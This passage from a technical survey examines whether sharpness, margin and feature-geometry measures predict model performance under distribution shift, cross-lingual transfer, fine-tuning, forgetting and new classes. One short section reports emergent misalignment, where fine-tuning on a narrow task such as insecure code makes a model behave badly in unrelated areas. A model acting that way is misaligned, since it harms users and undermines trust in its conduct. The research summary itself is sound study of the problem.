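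$$\frac{\tau_1+\tau_2}{2}\le 1-q .$$

Among the 72 CLIP models in an earlier section, at least 39% of model pairs ranked in opposite orders on ImageNet and ImageNet-A, so no single measure could average a tau above 0.61 on the two. Adaptive sharpness had a tau of 0.20 on ImageNet and −0.58 on ImageNet-A, an average of −0.19. The limit rules out a measure that is perfect on both, but it allows one much better than adaptive sharpness.

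How often real shifts favor different models depends on which models and shifts are compared. Adversarially trained networks perform about as well as ordinary ones on corrupted images but worse on ObjectNet. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found more generally that techniques that help with artificial image changes give little or no consistent benefit on natural shifts. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that a model's advantage can also disappear when the same kind of shift becomes only slightly stronger.

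One way to avoid the problem is to know which shifts are likely. In the two-feature example, A has the lower expected error if the true feature is more likely to reverse than the shortcut, and C does if the shortcut is more likely to reverse. If both are equally likely, each classifier has an expected error of 50%, so there is no basis for choosing between them. Nagarajan and colleagues build such knowledge into their theory by assuming that the true features keep the same distribution everywhere and only the shortcut changes. Several source domains could in principle reveal which features vary, but they point out that datasets such as PACS and VLCS have too few to represent all possible domains.

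Experiments by Puli and colleagues suggest how much this knowledge helps. They trained classifiers on three datasets with known shortcuts: CelebA (hair color, with gender as the shortcut), Waterbirds (bird type, with background) and CivilComments (toxicity, with mentions of demographic groups). They measured accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land. They chose the training settings once using validation data that identified these groups and once using only the class labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, with the groups known and then unknown. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples that a first model misclassifies, and the method in the last row penalizes large outputs to make margins more equal.

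| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Penalty on large outputs | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

Knowing the groups added 11 to 22 points on CelebA and made little difference on Waterbirds. Among the methods without this knowledge, the penalty on large outputs did best, which suggests that its assumption about the true feature suits these tasks. Each figure averages only two runs, and the CelebA results for ordinary training varied considerably.

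The other way to avoid the problem is to use data from the target, since a measure can then give the same model different values for different targets. Unlabeled data, which some of the predictors described earlier rely on, may not be enough, as the example of the two hospitals showed. In the two-feature example, the inputs cluster around (1, −3) and (−1, 3) whichever feature reverses, but a single labeled example is nearly enough to tell which classifier to trust. An input labeled 1 should lie near (1, −3) if the shortcut has reversed and near (−1, 3) if the true feature has, and choosing the nearer point correctly identifies the reversed feature 99.9% of the time.

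## When the target is a new language, task or set of classes

Under some shifts, a model has to work in a language it wasn't fine-tuned on, perform a new task, or recognize classes missing from its training data. A change of language can leave the labels unchanged, so the gaps defined earlier still apply. With a new task or new classes, the right answers change too, and subtracting target accuracy from source accuracy no longer makes much sense. Even so, one of the strongest results for a source-only measure comes from new classes. In 16 experiments with image classifiers, a measure of how varied a network's features are on source images had a correlation of at least 0.62 with accuracy on new classes, while the correlation for source accuracy ranged from −0.96 to 0.76.

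### Transfer between languages

In *Generalization Measures for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Bassi, Ataman and Cho (2024) tested distance from initialization, margin and sharpness on language models. They fine-tuned mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, on the English part of XNLI, where the task, as in MNLI, is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested the model on 14 other languages, including German, Hindi, Swahili and Thai, without further training.

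They fine-tuned mBERT in four ways: with a standard optimizer, with SAM, with a penalty on the Fisher information (a stand-in for curvature), and with MVR, which encourages the model to give the same answer however a word is split into pieces. They also fine-tuned mT5, another multilingual model, and repeated the experiment with three models on PAWS-X, a dataset in seven languages for testing whether models can recognize paraphrases.

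The table shows correlations with accuracy across languages, calculated separately for each model. "Old sharpness" follows Jiang and colleagues, and Bassi and colleagues designed "new sharpness" to replace it.

| Data | Model | Margin | New sharpness | Old sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | mBERT, standard | 0.801 | −0.845 | 0.249 |
| XNLI | mBERT, MVR | 0.818 | −0.793 | −0.471 |
| XNLI | mBERT, SAM | 0.874 | −0.584 | −0.166 |
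| XNLI | mBERT, Fisher penalty | 0.954 | −0.671 | −0.440 |
| XNLI | mT5 | 0.912 | −0.410 | – |
| PAWS-X | mBERT | 0.998 | −0.289 | – |
| PAWS-X | RoBERTa | 0.997 | −0.708 | – |
| PAWS-X | XLM | 0.995 | −0.622 | – |

Using the shift drop instead of accuracy would only reverse the signs in the table, since a single model has the same English accuracy whichever target language it is tested on.

However, these correlations compare languages, not models. A measure computed only on English data has the same value for every language. The margin and sharpness vary only because Bassi and colleagues computed them on labeled examples in each language, and anyone with such examples could measure accuracy directly.

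The margin correlations are also high because a margin is positive exactly when the answer is right, so a language with more right answers will almost always have a higher average margin.

The old sharpness measure requires a search for the largest radius α within which no change of the weights raises the loss above 0.1. In these models, the search often ended at one of its limits and produced extreme values. The new measure replaces it with a single step:

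1. Add a little random noise to the weights $w$, so that the gradient isn't zero.
2. Compute the gradient and move uphill by 0.05 times the gradient, to $w'$.
3. If $w'$ is farther from $w$ than a small fraction of the size of the weights, such as 5%, pull it back to that distance.
4. Take the difference in loss, $L(w')-L(w)$.

This is about five to ten times faster and resembles the one-step sharpness of Nakai and colleagues. But for a small step along the gradient $g$, the loss rises by about $0.05\,\|g\|^2$, so the measure depends mainly on the steepness of the loss rather than its curvature. Steepness depends on how often the model is wrong. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the slope with respect to the correct class's score has magnitude 0.01 when the model gives that class a probability of 0.99, and 0.7 when the probability is 0.3. Measured sharpness will therefore tend to be higher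 for languages in which the model makes many errors, which could explain the negative correlations without any special role for flatness.

The PAWS-X results for sharpness are also uncertain. With seven languages, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the three correlations does.

Distance from initialization is the only one of the three measures that needs no data from the target language. Bassi and colleagues compared it across mBERT models trained with different methods and random seeds, and found no strong relationship with accuracy. The models trained with the Fisher penalty moved far from their starting weights and did worse than the others. They were also among the flattest, but so were the SAM models, which generally had the best average accuracy. Low sharpness therefore occurred with both good and bad transfer in this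 small comparison.

### Equal pretraining loss, unequal transfer

Developers pretrain a language model to predict missing or upcoming words in a large body of text, then adapt it to other tasks. There is no gap in the earlier sense between these two stages, because the pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts words, while performance on the later task may be the share of sentences it classifies correctly after further training. One can still ask whether a property of the pretrained model predicts how well it will adapt.

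Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found that flatness predicted performance on new tasks among models with the same pretraining loss. They generated artificial text from known rules, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss and train models until their loss was close to it. They then tested the models on new tasks, often with a linear probe, which freezes the model and trains only a new linear classifier on its internal features.

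Flatness here is a low sum of curvatures of the pretraining loss. Three comparisons favored it:

- **Longer training.** After the loss had stopped falling, further training lowered the sum of curvatures and raised accuracy by 1.6 points on one dataset and 4.0 on another.
- **Larger models.** On the first dataset, as model size increased at nearly constant loss, the sum of curvatures fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.
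- **Sabotaged training.** An extra training objective was meant to harm later performance without affecting the pretraining loss. It raised the sum of curvatures from 8.0 to 19.3 and lowered accuracy from 55.7% to 50.2%.

Flatness can't be predicting an in-distribution gap in these experiments, because the models had unlimited text to train on and their loss on new text was practically the same as on the training text. In two of the three datasets, the inputs for the new task came from the same distribution as the pretraining text, and only the labels were new. Liu and colleagues left a systematic study of shifted inputs to future work.

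They also explain why longer training leads to flatter models. Several words can usually fill a blank, so even a perfect model has a loss above zero, and the gradients from individual examples never vanish. They prove, under some assumptions about the set of best solutions, that the noise from these gradients slowly moves the model along that set toward a lower sum of curvatures.

A second proof concerns strings of brackets. In pretraining, a small transformer is given a balanced string with one bracket hidden and predicts whether that bracket opens or closes. In "( ) ( _", for example, two opening brackets and one closing bracket are visible, so the hidden one must close. The new task is to count how many more brackets of one kind than the other a string contains. The strings are now arbitrary and mostly unbalanced, so here the inputs change as well as the task.

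One solution counts brackets with two units, only one of which is active at a time. Another fits the pretraining data with many random units whose contributions partly cancel, which makes the output more sensitive to changes in the weights. The counting solution is the flattest, and it transfers perfectly with high probability. But this result may depend on the architecture, because the transformer in the proof has no bias terms. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, adding bias terms to a small network made memorizing solutions as flat as ones that generalize.

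### Longer pretraining and sensitivity to change

With realistic text, longer pretraining can have the opposite effect. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it did up to 3% worse on a test of following instructions and about 2% worse on science questions. The problem didn't appear in a model with 7 billion parameters, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

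The checkpoints came from one run in which the learning rate fell over time, so later checkpoints had trained for longer but also at a lower learning rate. To separate these two effects, Springer and colleagues trained small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and let the learning rate fall to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the weights and measured how much worse the models predicted web text, which is a form of average-case sharpness. This sharpness increased steadily with the number of pretraining tokens. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to the longer-trained models.

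A linear model shows how learning more can make a network more fragile. Suppose that it learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest, and that noise of size γ then disturbs its two $d\times d$ weight matrices. Learning a feature of strength σ changes the loss after the disturbance by at least

$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma)\,\sigma .$$

With $d=100$ and γ = 0.05, the first term in the brackets is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 1 can lower the disturbed loss by up to 0.5, but learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by at least 0.06. Without noise, learning the weak feature would lower the loss by 0.04. Continuing to pretrain until the model learns such weak features therefore improves the original model but makes the disturbed one worse.

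Springer and colleagues don't think this contradicts the earlier study, because pretraining on web text rarely converges. Liu and colleagues' models had nothing left to learn and only became flatter, while Springer and colleagues' models were still learning weaker features. In both studies, the models that were less sensitive to changes in their weights adapted better.

### Learning rates and forgetting

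Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining because this reduces the pretraining loss. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compared this with keeping the rate constant. With 8 billion parameters, the constant rate gave a pretraining loss 0.127 above the best alternative, but after fine-tuning its average score was 1.1 points above the best model with a falling rate. With 1 billion parameters, the loss was 0.071 higher and the final score 0.3 points higher. The constant rate also led to flatter, less sensitive models.

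*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes a similar pattern within training runs. In one model, SmolLM, forgetting after fine-tuning increased suddenly at the point where the pretraining rate began to fall and sharpness grew. (Forgetting means that the model gets worse at what it learned in pretraining.)

These comparisons vary the learning rate, which could affect forgetting in ways other than through sharpness. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) targets sharpness more directly by using SAM for a short phase late in the training of a billion-parameter model. This reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on two mathematics datasets and one general instruction dataset, but not after fine-tuning on a music dataset.

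Flatness has a more direct connection to forgetting than to distribution shift. If fine-tuning changes the weights by δ, the pretraining loss near a minimum rises by about

$$L(w+\delta)-L(w)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta ,$$

where $H$ is the table of curvatures. This is the model's sharpness in the direction of δ. The usual argument for flatness under distribution shift has to assume that new data affect the loss roughly as a small change of weights would. In fine-tuning, the weights really do change, and the data used to measure forgetting stay the same. The direction still matters, since a loss that is steep in one direction causes no forgetting if fine-tuning moves the weights in another. That might be why results differ between datasets.

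The finding that flatter fine-tuned CLIP models did worse on unusual images doesn't necessarily contradict this. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured sharpness on ImageNet after fine-tuning, whereas forgetting depends on sharpness on the pretraining data before fine-tuning.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), a large study of models from two families fine-tuned on four commercial datasets, also separates performance on the new task from what the model retains. Among models with the same loss on held-out examples, the flatness of the fine-tuned model did not reliably help predict the quality of its answers. Held-out loss ranked models fairly well if they shared an architecture, dataset and training method, but not across model families.

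O'Neill and colleagues also found that the Muon optimizer reached flatter solutions than the more common AdamW on all four datasets. Answer quality was about equal, but the Muon models kept more of their general ability to follow instructions. This fits the connection between flatness and forgetting, but the learning rate for Muon was also about three times lower, which alone might explain the result.

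### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can also make it behave badly in unrelated areas, which is called emergent misalignment. No gap is defined here either, because the training loss and a score for good behavior measure different things.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* looks for ways to predict the broad effect, and reports tests of 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and dataset. None of the schedules produced a model that behaved better in general and had a similar or lower training loss. A norm or sharpness measure could help choose between models that have learned the narrow task equally well only if some of them behave better elsewhere, and changing the schedule produced no such models.

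Another predictor in the same work compares the activations that training and test prompts produce in the model before fine-tuning. The overlap between them could explain detailed differences in the model's behavior after fine-tuning. Like the feature distances of Vedantam and colleagues, this predictor requires inputs from the target but no labels.

### Measuring the variety of a network's features

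A network trained on ten classes has no output for an eleventh, so Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, tested whether its features are useful for new classes. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, froze them, and fitted linear probes on CIFAR-100, whose classes don't overlap with CIFAR-10's. They then measured the probes' accuracy on test images. None of the earlier gaps applies here, because subtracting probe accuracy from CIFAR-10 accuracy would compare a choice between 10 classes with a choice between 100, and the probes have trained on labeled target images.

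The study used several convolutional architectures and two optimizers, SGD and AdamW. Each combination was trained with four learning rates, four weight decay values and three random seeds. Every network had a training accuracy above 99% and a test accuracy between 88% and 95%.

The measures describe the features in the layer just before the output. All the images of one class form a cloud of points in the space of features, and the question is how many directions the cloud extends in. A simple answer is the participation ratio,

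$$\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the cloud in direction $i$. Four directions with equal variance give a value of 4. Variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.06, because nearly all the variation lies in one direction. (The logarithm of the participation ratio is the Rényi entropy with α = 2, which Zhang and colleagues apply to curvatures instead.)

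Effective dimension $D$ is similar but gives more weight to the points that matter for separating the classes. It comes from a theory that asks how many random combinations of features are enough to keep the classes separable at least half the time. For $P$ classes, that number is

$$N_{\text{crit}}=\frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1+R^{-2})} .$$

$R$ is the radius of the clouds relative to the distance of their centers from the origin. The effective utility Ψ lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the network has compressed its clouds without making the classes easier to separate. With two classes, $R=1$ and Ψ = 0.9, about 11 combinations are needed when the dimension is 10 and about 6 when it is 5, so a low dimension makes the source classes easier to separate.

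The relationship is reversed for accuracy on new classes, where networks with higher effective dimension did better. Chou and colleagues state in their conference slides that larger effective dimension and utility indicate failure, but this must be a mistake, because the correlations on the same slides are positive and the paper consistently treats low values as the warning sign.

The next table summarizes those correlations over 16 settings. Fourteen are combinations of architecture and optimizer with CIFAR-100 as the target, and the other two use ImageNet instead.

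| Measure on CIFAR-10 test images | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Effective utility | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Participation ratio | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Average distance within a class | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Sparsity | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Numerical rank | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Neural collapse | 0.30 | −0.50 | 0.89 |
| Training accuracy | 0.26 | −0.56 | 0.73 |
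| Test accuracy | −0.11 | −0.96 | 0.76 |

"Sparsity" here is the share of features that aren't zero, so a higher value means the features are less sparse. Numerical rank counts the directions in which a class varies noticeably. The neural-collapse measure compares variation within classes to variation between them, and a low value means each class has shrunk almost to a point.

The correlations for effective dimension and utility stand out more for their consistency than for their typical size. The participation ratio was nearly as good in most settings, but its correlation fell to 0.24 and 0.20 in two of the AdamW settings. Chou and colleagues describe statistical measures such as sparsity as weak and inconsistent. That seems somewhat harsh for sparsity, whose correlation was never clearly negative, though the correlation for neural collapse did change sign. The geometric measures gave similar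 results on training images, so they don't depend on held-out data.

Source accuracy did not reliably predict how well a network's features transferred. The correlation between the two was positive in all five AdamW settings but negative in nine of the eleven SGD settings. For one architecture trained with SGD, it was −0.96, so networks that were more accurate on CIFAR-10 generally had features that worked worse on CIFAR-100.

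A plausible explanation is that a network can get better at the classes it is trained on by discarding information needed to tell other classes apart. A network trained to tell cats from trucks, for example, can mostly ignore fur patterns, which would help to tell leopards from tigers. If the features within a class still vary in many directions, the network has probably kept more of this information. But untrained networks also have high-dimensional features, and these generalize badly, so dimension is useful only for comparing networks that do about equally well on the source.

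The networks in each setting also differ only in learning rate, weight decay and seed. As with the sharpness of the CLIP models, the correlation may partly come from how these choices affect a network rather than from dimension itself.

The result didn't carry over to corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the classes stay the same, the original classifier still works, and the ordinary gaps are defined. Source test accuracy was usually the best predictor of accuracy on the corrupted images, and the geometric pattern varied with the type of corruption. Features that distinguish leopards from tigers don't help a network recognize a blurred truck, so a measure that predicts performance on new classes very well can be of little use for predicting the same networks' performance under noise or blur.

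### Choosing between pretrained models

Chou and colleagues then applied their measures to published ImageNet models. They chose 20 architectures for which PyTorch offers two sets of weights, an older set (v1) and a newer set (v2) with higher ImageNet accuracy. For each architecture, they predicted that the version with clearly higher effective dimension and utility would do better with linear probes on nine other datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions. If the two measures disagreed or the difference was too small, they made no prediction.

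For one RegNet model, for example, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7% but lowered effective dimension from 11.4 to 9.2, and accuracy on cars fell from 54.0% to 40.5%.

The predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Source accuracy was right in only 37% of cases, but it is a weak baseline because it always favors v2. Always choosing v1 would have been right about 63% of the time, and on the same 126 comparisons it is right in 85, or 67%. The geometric measures' whole advantage over that rule comes from one architecture, WideResNet, where they favored v2 and were right on eight of nine datasets. On the largest vision transformer, only one of their nine predictions was right. Other geometric measures and pairs of measures scored between 62% and 76%, so effective dimension and utility weren't clearly the best choice.

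The results for pets differ from the rest. The newer weights did better there for 11 of the 14 architectures with predictions, probably because ImageNet contains many dog breeds and is closer to this dataset than to cars or aircraft.

The advantage of the older weights also depends on keeping the features frozen. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks on flowers and cars, the networks that started from the older weights sometimes learned faster at first, but both versions reached similar accuracy in the end.
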